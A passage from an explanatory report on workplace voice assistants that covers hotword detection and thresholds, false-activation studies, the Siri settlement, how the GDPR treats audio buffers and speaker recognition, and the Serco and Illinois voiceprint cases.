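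6. If the larger network accepts it too, the device activates. A server may then run another check and cancel the activation.

The fourth step has to cope with people who speak at different speeds. Number the sounds in the hotword i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let t count the frames. The running score is

F(i, t) = q(i, t) + max{F(i, t − 1) + s(i), F(i − 1, t − 1) + m(i − 1)}

q(i, t) is the network's score for sound i at frame t. At each frame, the software either stays on the same sound or moves on from the previous one, whichever gives the higher total. The terms s and m adjust for how long each sound usually lasts. A drawn-out "Hey Siiiri" therefore scores well, but "Siri, hey" does not.

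A shorter hotword gives the software less sound to analyse. Since 2023 Apple's devices have also responded to "Siri" alone. The company calls this hotword phonetically challenging and says that words such as "seriously" and "cereal" can set off a device. If the firm can choose its hotword, it should pick a long phrase that nobody uses at work.

A detector also needs a very low error rate because it makes decisions constantly. The one in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) scores a 1.5-second stretch of sound every tenth of a second, or 36,000 times an hour. To keep false acceptances down to 0.1 an hour, it can make only one in 360,000 scores. The small keyword models in *Scalable Keyword Spotting via Modular Network Expansion* (2026) missed 2.71 per cent of keywords on average at a false-acceptance rate of 1 per cent, which is a respectable result for sorting separate clips. On an always-on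 device, 1 per cent of 36,000 scores would be 360 errors an hour, although neighbouring errors would merge into fewer activations. The firm should therefore ask vendors for false acceptances per hour, not just a percentage.

### Where to set the threshold

The device activates if the score is at least the threshold, θ. Raising θ produces fewer false acceptances and more false rejections, and lowering it does the opposite.

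Suppose a hotword detector gives a score of 0.52 when a technician says "Alexa" in a noisy workshop, and 0.55 when a colleague says the similar-sounding "a lesson". A threshold of 0.5 would accept both phrases, and a threshold of 0.6 would reject both. Any threshold low enough to accept "Alexa" here would also accept "a lesson", so only a better detector can separate them.

Some vendors vary the threshold. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues broke into the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo and found that it normally activated at scores above 0.57. While the speaker was playing music or handling a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, which made it easier to trigger. Apple's 2017 detector became more sensitive for a few seconds after a score just below the threshold, in case somebody had said the hotword and was about to repeat it.

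According to the EDPB, vendors that process speech on servers tend to set a fairly low threshold on the device, so that it almost never misses a genuine request, and then rely on a stricter check on the server. The low threshold is convenient for the person giving the command, but it sends more of the conversation of people nearby to the vendor. A device at work should lean towards false rejections by default, because the technician can repeat a missed command, while a false acceptance can send a stranger's remark out of the building.

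This has a limit, because Apple reports that false rejections are more common in noisy places, and a workshop is noisy. If the glasses ignore a technician three times in a row, the technician will stop using them or switch on continuous recording, which is worse. The firm should look for a product with adjustable sensitivity, a feature Google introduced for its speakers in April 2020, and set the level during a trial in the workshop.

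Better engineering can also lower both error rates at once. *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection* (2020) tested a detector that waits for a little more sound when its first score is uncertain. The detector delayed only 3 per cent of genuine activations and cut false rejections by 66 per cent without increasing the rate of false acceptances. A vendor could instead use such a gain to raise the threshold, so that the device records people nearby by mistake less often.

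### Why the location of the second check matters

Suppose the firm turns on the hotword for 50 devices: the room device, the ten pairs of glasses and 39 laptops. They are on standby for 9 hours a day on 220 days a year. If each one makes 0.1 false acceptances an hour, which is an assumed rate, the total is

50 × 9 × 220 × 0.1 = 9,900 accidental activations a year.

If a second check rejects 90 per cent of the 9,900 clips and runs on the devices, 990 clips leave the devices. If it runs on the vendor's server, all 9,900 leave, because the server has to receive a clip before it can reject it. Nobody in the room would notice the difference, because both products make the same number of visible mistakes.

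The assumed 90 per cent is close to what Apple's engineers achieved. *Knowledge Transfer for Efficient On-device False Trigger Mitigation* (Dighe, Marchi and colleagues, 2020) describes an on-device check that stopped 87 per cent of false activations and let through 99 per cent of genuine requests. At that rate, 1,287 clips from false activations would still leave the firm's devices. If people made four genuine requests a day on each device, or 44,000 a year across the firm, the check would wrongly block 440 of them, which seems acceptable given how many false activations it would stop.

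Counting clips somewhat exaggerates the benefit of the local check, because the server cuts off the clips it rejects. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo uploaded one to two seconds before the server stopped it, including about half a second from before the supposed hotword. When the server also accepted the activation, the speaker could easily upload ten seconds or more. At 1.5 seconds for each rejected clip and 10 for each accepted one, the server-side design sends about 6.5 hours of accidental audio a year, and the local design 2.75 hours. The local check therefore cuts the number of clips by 90 per cent but the amount of audio by only 57 per cent. To reduce the remaining audio, the firm needs a better check or a shorter limit on each recording.

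The share of recordings that are accidental also depends on how often people use a device. At the assumed rate, each device activates by mistake 0.9 times a day. If staff make ten requests a day to a device, about 8 per cent of its activations are accidental. If they make only one, the share is 47 per cent. A laptop that hardly anyone talks to therefore makes almost as many accidental recordings as intended ones, and the firm should turn off its hotword detection.

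### How often devices activate by mistake

Schönherr and colleagues also measured how often smart speakers activate by accident. They put 11 of them in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and played 24-hour samples of television series, news and speech recordings twice each. Light sensors on the indicator lamps registered every activation. The researchers then replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and two people checked that it did not contain the hotword or a related word.

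The table gives the results for the seven English hotwords. The hourly rates are the counts divided by the 312 hours of distinct audio. They may be slightly high because each sample had two chances to trigger a speaker. The last column covers recordings of dinner parties, the material most like a meeting.

| Hotword | Accidental activations in 312 hours | Per hour | In 24 hours of dinner parties |
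|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 100 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Computer | 80 | 0.26 | 3 |
| Echo | 43 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Amazon | 67 | 0.21 | 10 |
| OK/Hey Google | 23 | 0.07 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Hey/Cortana | 198 | 0.63 | 1 |

For most hotwords, the servers also accepted about half of the accidental activations. Microsoft's server was much stricter and accepted only 8 of Cortana's accidental activations. Typical confusions were "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". None of the speakers activated during six hours of noise without speech or music.

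Accidental activations varied by language. The same episodes of a comedy triggered the wake word "Computer" nine times in English and once in German. But smart speakers easily mistake the German "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") for "Amazon", which would be a nuisance in offices where people discuss weekend shifts.

An employer might count more errors than the researchers did, because the researchers excluded words related to the hotword, such as "Alexander", and cases in which someone said the hotword without addressing the smart speaker. For example, news programmes contained "Amazon" 62 times, referring to the company or the rainforest. The detector worked correctly in these cases, but nobody had made a request.

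In a similar study the same year, *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television near smart speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom. In some cases the speakers activated 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times for every 10,000 words. At the per-word rate, a lively meeting at 150 words a minute, or 9,000 an hour, would set off a device more than once an hour.

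Both studies are out of date for particular products because vendors have since replaced the software. Their method also makes errors more likely, since a television one metre away produces more speech than most offices do. The assumed rate of 0.1 false activations an hour lies within their range, but the range is wide. At the Cortana rate, the firm's 50 devices would activate by mistake about 63,000 times a year, and at the "Hey Siri" rate about 2,900 times.

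More recent research does not suggest that the problem has gone away. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* set its threshold to miss as few keywords as possible while allowing up to 0.5 false alarms an hour, five times the assumed rate. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes an ear-worn prototype with a tiny hotword detector. The detector classified only 73.9 per cent of its validation clips correctly, and its designers set it to favour few false activations. The prototype was trained on synthetic speech, but it shows how little computing power a small wearable can spare for detection.

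A firm can test a device by playing radio programmes to it in an empty room, so that the device records no staff. If false acceptances occur independently at a rate of r an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1 an hour, the firm has to run the device for 30 hours without a false acceptance. Apple wanted to estimate rates as low as one a week, which helps to explain why it used thousands of hours of test recordings.

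The firm should repeat the test after major updates. *Scalable Keyword Spotting* reports that retraining a whole model to recognise new words raised its miss rate on the old words from 2.71 to 69.08 per cent. The paper also describes methods that avoid most of this increase, but a customer cannot see which method a vendor used.

### The Siri recordings

People may listen to recordings that a device makes by accident. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* recounts that in July 2019 the Guardian published the allegations of a whistleblower who had listened to Siri recordings for an Apple subcontractor. The report led to a class action in California, *Lopez v. Apple*. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri had activated when nobody said "Hey Siri" and recorded private conversations, and that Apple had shared recordings with third parties. Some reported seeing advertisements for things they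 had only talked about, such as a surgical procedure discussed with a doctor.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle the Siri litigation. A federal judge gave final approval on 16 October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the law firms that represented the plaintiffs. People who owned Siri devices between September 2014 and December 2024 could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices, and payments began in January 2026 (TechRepublic's *$95M Payout*). Apple continues to deny wrongdoing, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's Siri Payments Begin After Claims the Assistant Recorded Personal Moments*.

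The parties settled, so no court decided how often Siri had activated by mistake or whether Apple had used the recordings for advertising. The advertising claim is weaker, since an advertisement for something a person has just discussed can have many other causes. The claim about accidental recordings is consistent with researchers' laboratory measurements.

The settlement paid device owners, so a visitor whose voice an owner's phone had picked up could not claim for that recording. Apple has since changed its practice. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, users now have to opt in before the company may review their audio, and only its own employees have access. But the device owner is again the one who opts in. In the maintenance firm, a technician could then agree to the review of a customer's voice, so the administrator should lock the setting for everyone.

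### Whether the buffer counts as processing

Most of the time, a device on standby does not activate, and its buffer overwrites itself every few seconds. The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, even if nobody makes a recording in the everyday sense. Vendors often say that a device on standby records nothing, but this does not establish that the device falls outside the GDPR.

The buffer holds the speech of people nearby, and any of it might be uploaded. When the Echo activated, it uploaded half a second of sound from before the hotword, and the device cannot predict which half-second that will be. This undermines the objection that buffered speech is not personal data because nobody can identify a speaker from memory that no human can read. The objection would be a good one if the sound could never leave the buffer.

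Article 4(2) GDPR defines processing as "any operation" on personal data, automated or not, and lists collection, storage and erasure as examples. The definition sets no minimum duration. A device on standby collects sound, stores it briefly, analyses it and erases it, so it performs at least three of the listed operations many times a minute.

The buffer is better regarded as processing, though of a very mild kind. The EDPB's guidelines are not entirely clear on this. They describe the analysis of sound on standby as continuous, but also state that "personal data are processed from the first interaction with the VVA" (virtual voice assistant). A vendor could read this as meaning that nothing before then counts as processing. However, that passage is about the different groups of people who use an assistant, and a loose phrase in guidance can't narrow the definition in the regulation.

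The employer is the controller while the device is on standby, because it decided to put a microphone in the room and to leave the hotword on. This holds even though the employer has no access to the buffer. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, the CJEU held that an organisation can be a controller without having access to the data. The vendor designed the buffer and set the detection threshold, but if the sound never leaves the device, the vendor receives no data and is only the manufacturer, which Article 25 does not bind.

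To justify the buffer, the firm can rely on its legitimate interest in letting technicians work with both hands. The intrusion is slight if the buffer is short and no other program can read it. The firm should ask the vendor how long the buffer is. A detector that scores 1.5 seconds of sound at a time needs a buffer of a few seconds at most. If a product holds thirty seconds, the extra sound must serve some other purpose, and the firm needs to know what that purpose is.

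### Why accidental clips have to be deleted

A false acceptance makes this mild processing more serious, because a clip of someone's conversation now exists outside the buffer. According to the EDPB, this can happen when the software mistakes another word for the hotword, or when someone has changed the hotword without telling everyone and a visitor says it without realising it is the hotword.

The person doesn't want anything from the assistant in either case, so the ePrivacy Directive's exception for what is strictly necessary to provide a requested service is very unlikely to apply. The EDPB also considers it "highly unlikely" that an accidental activation could count as consent. Consent has to be an unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, and saying something that happens to sound like the hotword doesn't show that the person wants to be recorded.

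Apple now runs its whole detection system on the device where the hardware is recent enough, so for many products sending clips to a server is a choice. This weakens the case a vendor might make that a server-side check is part of the service. The vendor might argue that other people do make requests, and that the server has to receive these along with the false acceptances because the device alone cannot tell them apart. But it is hard to call sending the 8,910 clips that the server rejects in the firm's example strictly necessary when a comparable product would never have sent them.

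Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller who becomes aware of accidentally collected data must check whether it has a legal basis for each purpose, and otherwise delete the data. The guidelines are stricter about accidental recordings found during a review, which the provider should delete immediately, along with all associated data, and not use for any purpose.

The duty to delete an accidental recording depends on the vendor being aware of it, and the EDPB counts automated review as a way of becoming aware. A server carries out such a review when it cancels an activation because it did not find the hotword. The vendor then legally knows that the clip is accidental and should delete it immediately. The contract can state this in one sentence, and should also cover the transcript and the log entry, since an entry that places someone in the meeting room at 19:40 is associated data.

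Vendors have a reason to keep clips recorded by mistake, because a detector's own mistakes are the best material for correcting it. In 2017 Apple estimated its false alarms every week from samples of users' real data. If all vendors deleted every mistake at once, detectors might improve more slowly, which would harm everyone near a microphone. However, vendors can also use sounds that don't come from people recorded without their knowledge. Schönherr and colleagues published more than 1,000 sounds that set off speakers by accident and showed how to generate new ones with a pronouncing dictionary and a synthetic voice. Volunteers can supply others.

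The firm also does not need the clips to count its devices' mistakes. An entry such as "Room device, week 12: four cancelled activations" contains no speech or information about who was in the room.

### Assistants without a hotword

Some assistants do not use a hotword. A meeting note-taker records from when someone starts it until someone stops it. Pendants and other wearables can run all day. *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) reports that some technology workers near San Francisco use note-taking apps such as Granola at work, in bars and on dates.

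In November 2026 Apple released a test version of two such features for its newest watches. They are not available in the EU at first, so the firm's staff cannot switch them on, but they illustrate alternatives to a hotword. One, Live Rewind, keeps a rolling buffer. When the wearer presses the watch's crown twice, it displays the last 15 seconds of speech as text, and a chime alerts people nearby.

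The other feature, Siri Recap, writes summaries of conversations throughout the day. 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work* explains that a small AI model on the watch detects whether people nearby are talking. If they are, the sound goes to a protected part of the chip that neither the wearer nor Apple can read. The paired phone transcribes it and cuts the text to less than half its length, and Apple's servers summarize the shortened text. According to Apple, no audio recording ever exists, the summaries do not identify who said what, and the servers do not keep the text. Rijo (2026), in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, points out that people nearby get no signal while Siri Recap is running.

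Apple designed Siri Recap to favour conversations the wearer takes part in. Cox wore the watch over a long weekend with the feature always on. It summarised a therapy session Cox's partner had and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. In a café, it picked up the barista and other customers talking about their holidays while Cox was typing and not paying attention. Tangermann (2026) reports in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* that another reviewer's watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were part of the reviewer's life.

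These are a few people's experiences with a test version and do not give an error rate, but they point to a difference between hotword and speech detectors. A hotword detector that reacts to a stranger's conversation has made a mistake that engineers can count and reduce, while a speech detector that does the same has worked as intended, because people were talking. To ignore such conversations, the device would have to work out whether the wearer is taking part, which is much harder than spotting a phrase. This would be easier if the watch could recognise its owner's voice, but that would require biometric data.

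Apple's safeguards are considerable and address some of the concerns about hackers and curious employees. The GDPR still applies to the feature, because transcribing and summarising a conversation is processing whether or not anyone keeps the audio. An employer who gave staff these watches for work would have to justify every conversation the watches summarised.

Glasses can also wait for a visual cue, such as a raised hand or the number plate on a machine. The camera has to stay on and software has to analyse every frame to spot the cue, so the glasses need a rolling buffer of images. A false acceptance produces a picture. The threshold works as it does for sound, but the standby phase is more intrusive because the camera captures the face of everyone the technician looks at. A visual cue offers the firm little that a spoken one does not.

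### A button, a schedule or a detected meeting

A device without a hotword needs some other limit on when it records. A button is the clearest limit, because somebody has to decide to press it and others can see it happen. In Live Rewind, though, pressing the button captures what people said before the press, and the chime comes too late to warn them. The firm should have its devices start recording at the press and save nothing from before it.

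A schedule is easy to set but is a poor guide to the purpose of a recording. The watch can limit its summaries to working hours or to the workplace, which is where the firm would least want them. In the meeting room, a schedule based on bookings would start recording even if the participants had decided against it, and would continue if they finished early and began to gossip. A schedule works better as an outer limit on another method. If the room has bookings for four hours a day, hotword detection can stay off for the other five. At the assumed rate, this cuts the room's accidental activations from 198 a year to 88. The reduction would be smaller if the room is mostly empty outside bookings, because few accidental activations happen in an empty room.

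Software can also detect a meeting from the sound of several voices or from a video call in progress, but it can't determine whether people want minutes or have been told about the assistant. If it starts recording by mistake, it captures a conversation nobody meant to record, whereas if it stops by mistake, the chair has to press the button again. The firm can therefore require a person to start every recording and let software end it when the room falls silent or people leave.

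The firm has a good reason to use a hotword only on the glasses, and it can still limit when their detector runs. In 2017 the Apple Watch ran its detector only after the wearer had raised a wrist, mainly to save the battery. The glasses could run theirs only while the technician has a work order open. At the assumed rate, ten pairs on standby for nine hours a day would activate by accident 1,980 times a year. If technicians have a work order open for three hours a day, that falls to 660, and if an on-device check rejects 90 per cent of those activations, 66 clips a year leave the glasses. The glasses should also return to standby a few seconds after each request, so that a technician who forgets about them does not go on recording the customer.

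## Telling speakers and faces apart, and identifying them

When somebody in the pump meeting says "I'll order the seals by Friday", the minutes are of little use unless they name that person. Many assistants label a transcript by speaker. Some only tell the eight voices apart during the meeting, while others recognise an employee's voice from one meeting to the next. A vendor may advertise either one as "speaker recognition", but the GDPR treats them very differently.

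### Detection, diarisation, verification and identification

Detection establishes only that someone is speaking or that a face is in the picture. A room camera needs only detection to zoom in on whoever is talking. Diarisation splits a recording by speaker and can label the parts "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" without needing anyone's name. Verification checks one claimed identity. If someone says "I'm Jonas", the software compares the voice only with Jonas's stored voiceprint. Identification works without a claimed identity, by searching everyone on file for a match.

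Diarisation, verification and identification usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a voice or a face. A neural network turns a few seconds of speech into perhaps 192 numbers. Its developers train it on recordings of thousands of people until it produces similar lists for the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. For faces, a program first finds and straightens the face in the picture, and then a network computes the numbers. An embedding stored for later comparison is called a voiceprint or a face template.

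To compare two embeddings a and b, the software calculates a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If embeddings had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would attribute the first pair to one person and the second pair to two different people. Setting this threshold involves the same trade-off as setting the one for hotwords.

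A typical diarisation program removes the silences, cuts the speech into stretches of a second or two and computes an embedding for each. It then merges the most similar stretches into groups until no two groups have a similarity score above a set threshold, and numbers the groups. If the threshold is too low, the program treats two engineers with similar voices as one speaker, and if it is too high, the program counts an engineer who leans back from the microphone as two.

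Researchers calculate the diarisation error rate by adding up the speech the program missed, the noise it took for speech and the speech it credited to the wrong person, then dividing the total by the amount of speech. In a meeting with 50 minutes of speech, errors of two, one and three minutes give a rate of 12 per cent. The rate does not show which sentences were affected, so the firm cannot tell from it whether the three misattributed minutes were harmless small talk or included an "I'll do it" that gives a task to the wrong engineer.

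### When a voice or face becomes special-category data

Article 4(14) GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless one of its exceptions applies. Biometric data therefore fall under this prohibition only if the controller processes them in order to identify someone, not merely because they could be used that way.

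Under Recital 51, photographs are not automatically special-category data. They count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. By the same reasoning, a recording of the pump meeting is not biometric data merely because somebody could compute voiceprints from it, although the words may still reveal someone's health.

Suppose the assistant labels a voice "Speaker 2" and deletes all embeddings when the meeting ends. The embeddings may well meet the definition in Article 4(14), since they could be used to recognise the same person again. But Article 9 probably does not apply, because the purpose is to separate eight voices and the software does not try to establish whose they are. Article 9 could still apply if picking one engineer out of eight counts as unique identification, and no CJEU judgment has settled this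 point for diarisation. On that reading, however, the purpose test would exclude little, because any tool that separates people singles them out in some sense.

The chair can replace "Speaker 2" with "Jonas" by hand without changing this result, because the name comes from the chair's memory. The transcript becomes ordinary personal data about a named person. However, some tools then save the embedding under that name, which means the chair has enrolled Jonas in a recognition system, perhaps without noticing.

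If the tool recognises Speaker 2 the following week, Article 9 applies even if nobody ever enters a name, because the tool keeps the embedding to establish that this is the same person. The EDPB took this view of faces in its 2020 guidelines on video devices, using the example of a shop that stores templates to detect returning customers. The firm can require the assistant to delete every embedding by the end of the meeting and never compare embeddings from different meetings. The contract should include both requirements, and the administrator should switch off any "remember this speaker" function.

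Verification also falls under Article 9. In the EDPB's example, several people share an assistant and each enrols a voice model. When one of them asks for the day's meetings, the assistant compares the voice with the enrolled models before it opens the diary. The EDPB requires both explicit consent and an alternative that does not use biometrics.

An employer can rely on few other exceptions. Article 9(2)(b) covers processing that is necessary to meet obligations or exercise rights under employment law, if EU or national law or a collective agreement authorises it. No employment law requires the maintenance firm to recognise voices in a project meeting. A works agreement could not make up for the missing obligation, because the CJEU lets courts fully review whether the processing is necessary.

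### False matches in a firm of 200

The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. A rate of 0.1 per cent sounds excellent. Suppose the firm has enrolled all 200 employees and a visitor says a sentence in the meeting room. The software compares the visitor's voice with 200 voiceprints, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

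1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

With 300 visitors a year, the software would mistake about 54 of them for employees. If it only had to check a visitor's claim to be Jonas, the chance of a false match would be 0.1 per cent, because it would make a single comparison. If it searched only the voiceprints of the eight people invited to the meeting, the chance would be 0.8 per cent. To get below 1 per cent while searching all 200 voiceprints, the firm would need a false-match rate of about 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000 comparisons. It could achieve this by raising the threshold, but the software would then fail to recognise more of the firm's staff.

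In practice, the 200 comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same sentence from the same visitor. A visitor who sounds like one employee probably sounds like several. Fewer than 18 per cent of visitors would therefore get a false match, but those who did would match several employees and would probably be falsely matched again on their next visit.

An average rate also hides differences between groups. Suppose half the pairs of speakers in the vendor's test were a man and a woman, and none of these pairs falsely matched. An average of 0.1 per cent then means a rate of 0.2 per cent between two people of the same sex. In a firm with 160 men and 40 women, a male visitor would have a 27 per cent chance of a false match and a female visitor an 8 per cent chance. The EDPB wants providers to check that accuracy is similar for all demographic groups. The firm should ask for separate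 figures for the languages and accents its staff speak, measured with a microphone across the room.

The effect of a false match depends on what the assistant uses the match for. In the minutes, it attributes a customer's remark to an employee, which someone can correct. If the assistant uses voices to control access, the customer could hear Jonas's appointments read aloud.

### Comparing the voices of people who never enrolled

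An assistant that recognises 200 employees by voice must also analyse the voices of other people, because it has to compare each voice with the enrolled ones to determine whether it matches. According to the EDPB, the assistant therefore processes the voices of "non-registered and accidental users" for the purpose of uniquely identifying them. It may also store their voice models to distinguish them from enrolled users.

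The device compares a visitor's voice with those on the list to find out whether the visitor is on it, even if the vendor has no interest in identifying strangers and the comparison finds no match. Similarly, the German Federal Constitutional Court held in 2018 that when police cameras check number plates against a wanted list, they interfere with the rights of every driver, including those whose plates produce no match and whose data the system deletes at once. That judgment concerned the state, not an employer, but the technical situation is the same.

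The visitor has not given explicit consent, and no other exception in Article 9 obviously fits, so continuous voice recognition is very hard to justify in a room that visitors use. Face recognition on the technicians' glasses would raise the same problem for everyone the technicians pass.

The EDPB's main remedy is to let the user start each recognition. The user says "identification", or the assistant asks "do you wish to be identified" and waits for a yes. For a sensitive service such as a bank account, the check can run only when the user opens that application. This limits the problem to a few seconds, but in a room with twelve people, someone else may still talk over the answer. The device should analyse only that answer and discard the embedding immediately if nobody matches.

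The EDPB also recommends that voice models be generated, stored and matched only on the device. It wants providers to use techniques that protect biometric templates. Some of these transform a voiceprint with a secret key, so that if a thief copies the transformed version, the provider can cancel it and issue another. This does not help if the thief obtains a recording of the voice itself, because the speaker cannot replace their voice.

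Even when voices are matched locally, copies of a voice template can end up on many devices. The EDPB therefore tells controllers to explain whether turning on voice identification on one device also turns it on for every device with the same account, and for devices owned by others. Otherwise, an engineer who enrols on a laptop could later discover that the meeting room device recognises their voice too.

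### What the firm would gain

The best argument for identifying speakers in meetings is that people speak in the first person. Someone reading a transcript without names can't tell who said "I'll order the seals" or "my technicians will need two days." Wrong names are worse than none, since the GDPR requires accurate data. Speaker labels also help the engineer who is hard of hearing and reads captions, because with eight people in the room it can be hard to see who is talking.

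An assistant can usually tell speakers apart and identify them without comparing voices. In a video call, each participant has a separate log-in and usually a separate audio stream, so the platform can label each stream with an account name. In the meeting room, where eight people share one device, the firm can give each seat a microphone and enter the seating plan beforehand. The microphone with the strongest signal then shows who is speaking. A microphone array can also locate the speaker's seat from the direction of the sound. These methods fail when people change seats or two people share a laptop, but the mistakes are easy to understand and correct.

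The pump meeting needs even less, because its minutes leave out who argued what and need names only for tasks. The chair can say "Jonas orders the seals by Friday" when summing up, and speech recognition will put the name in the text. The firm can therefore leave diarisation off for this meeting, though live captions are a good reason to turn it on, with seat labels where possible.

Access control is a stronger reason to identify speakers, because the room device should not read out someone's diary to whoever asks. The EDPB points out that an assistant without access control would let anyone nearby see, change or delete other users' data, and that attackers have sent commands to assistants by radio, laser and inaudible ultrasound. A spoken password is a poor solution, since everyone in the room hears it. Recognising users by voice is convenient, but a recording or a good synthetic copy may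 get past the software. As ABC News notes, voiceprints can also give access to bank accounts, so a stolen one could harm an employee outside work.

The EDPB objects to physical tokens because somebody has to create, distribute and manage them. Most employers already do this for the staff badges that open their doors. At the maintenance firm, the department head could hold a badge against the room device before asking for personal appointments. Commands such as dimming the lights need no identification.

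An employer may still want to offer voice recognition on the basis of consent. Employees' consent is rarely free, but it becomes more credible the better the alternative is. However, if the badge works equally well for everybody, the employer can hardly show that it needs the voiceprints. The strongest remaining case is that of an individual, such as an employee whose disability makes a badge hard to use and who asks to use voice recognition instead.

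The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would add an exception to Article 9 for verification. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions) welcome the exception because it covers only one-to-one comparison to confirm a claimed identity, and only if the biometric data or the means of checking them are under the person's sole control. In practice, the template would be stored only on something the person carries, such as a badge, or encrypted with a key that only that person holds.

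The two bodies insist that less intrusive methods should still come first where they work. They also want to delete the draft's statement that such verification is unlikely to create significant risks, because large-scale use could create them. If the exception becomes law, a technician could unlock the store for dangerous tools with a badge that holds a face template. The exception would not cover an AI note-taker that searches a company's voiceprints.

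### Serco Leisure

Paying staff for the hours they work is a more serious reason to identify them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined this use at Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres. Serco introduced biometric attendance checks in May 2017, according to DLA Piper. On 23 February 2024 the ICO (2024) announced that it had ordered Serco and associated organisations to stop the checks. They had unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. All 38 sites used face recognition, and two also scanned fingerprints.

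The ICO found that the organisations had failed to show why the checks were necessary or proportionate when ID cards or fobs were available. They had not proactively offered employees an alternative, and the scans appeared to be a condition of getting paid. The ICO gave them three months to stop the checks and destroy all biometric data that the law did not require them to keep. Slaughter and May's *ICO’s Serco enforcement for biometric data use* adds that Serco had not established a lawful basis or met the separate condition for processing special-category data.

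Employers usually defend biometric clocks by saying that one worker can clock in for another with a borrowed fob. This does happen, but the average Serco site had just over 50 employees, few enough for a manager to notice who was missing. The Serco order applied the UK's version of the GDPR and does not bind EU authorities. Even so, an employer that wants voiceprints for its minutes has a weaker purpose than paying correct wages, and at least as many alternatives to biometrics.

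### The Illinois lawsuits

Much of the US litigation over voiceprints relies on the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which Illinois passed in 2008. It requires private companies to publish a retention schedule, to tell people in writing what they collect, why and for how long, and to obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, which makes large class actions attractive.

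On 18 November 2025, Katelin Cruz joined a virtual meeting of an Illinois organisation in which another participant had turned on the note-taker Fireflies. Werman and Frawley's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), which they filed for Cruz a month later, alleges that Fireflies recorded Cruz's voice and created a voiceprint, although Cruz had no account and had signed nothing. It infers the voiceprint largely from the company's advertised promise to identify different speakers, and from a transcript that attributed statements to Cruz.

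That inference may be wrong, because diarisation need not leave a lasting voiceprint and the name could have come from the meeting log-in. But an outsider cannot check, and the complaint also alleges that Fireflies told participants nothing about biometric data. A second plaintiff, Ethan Fricker, made similar claims against the company in a suit that Top Class Actions (2026) reported in March. The claims in both suits are so far only allegations.

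The case against Otter has advanced further. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reported the first biometric claim that August. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reported that a year later a federal judge in California allowed the BIPA and wiretapping claims in the combined litigation to proceed. The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims but let the plaintiffs amend them.

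Otter argued that it only follows the instructions of whoever holds the account or hosts the meeting, so it is not an outside eavesdropper. The court found it plausible that Otter used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), but it has not decided whether the allegations are true. The distinction between following a customer's instructions and using data for one's own purposes resembles the GDPR's distinction between a processor and a controller.

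Larger companies face similar suits. *Illinois BIPA Suits Target Voice Data* (2026), a news digest, describes one over diarisation in Microsoft Teams. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) reported another against Zoom in September.

In an Illinois federal court, Amazon argued that one plaintiff had never enrolled in its Voice ID feature and was therefore a "total stranger" whom it could not identify by voice. The court refused to dismiss the case, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*.

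Unlike Article 9, BIPA can apply without any claim that the data was used for identification. A court adopted this reading of BIPA in a case against a haulage company, as Troutman Pepper Locke reports. A case against Meta depends on whether its voice-processing systems and account data could identify users by their voices, which Dinzeo (2026) describes as a factual dispute in *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes that companies run a legal risk even if they never use voice data to identify anyone. Meta won a separate voiceprint case under Californian law in September 2026 because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use, according to Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*.

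A note-taker that labels a voice "Speaker 2" and then deletes its embeddings might therefore be easier to defend under Article 9 than under BIPA. The European firm can rely on that difference only if it knows what the software does. Before buying, it should ask the vendor in writing whether the product computes voice embeddings, when it deletes them, whether it compares them across meetings, and whether it can take speakers' names from log-ins instead.

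## Processing on the device instead of in the cloud

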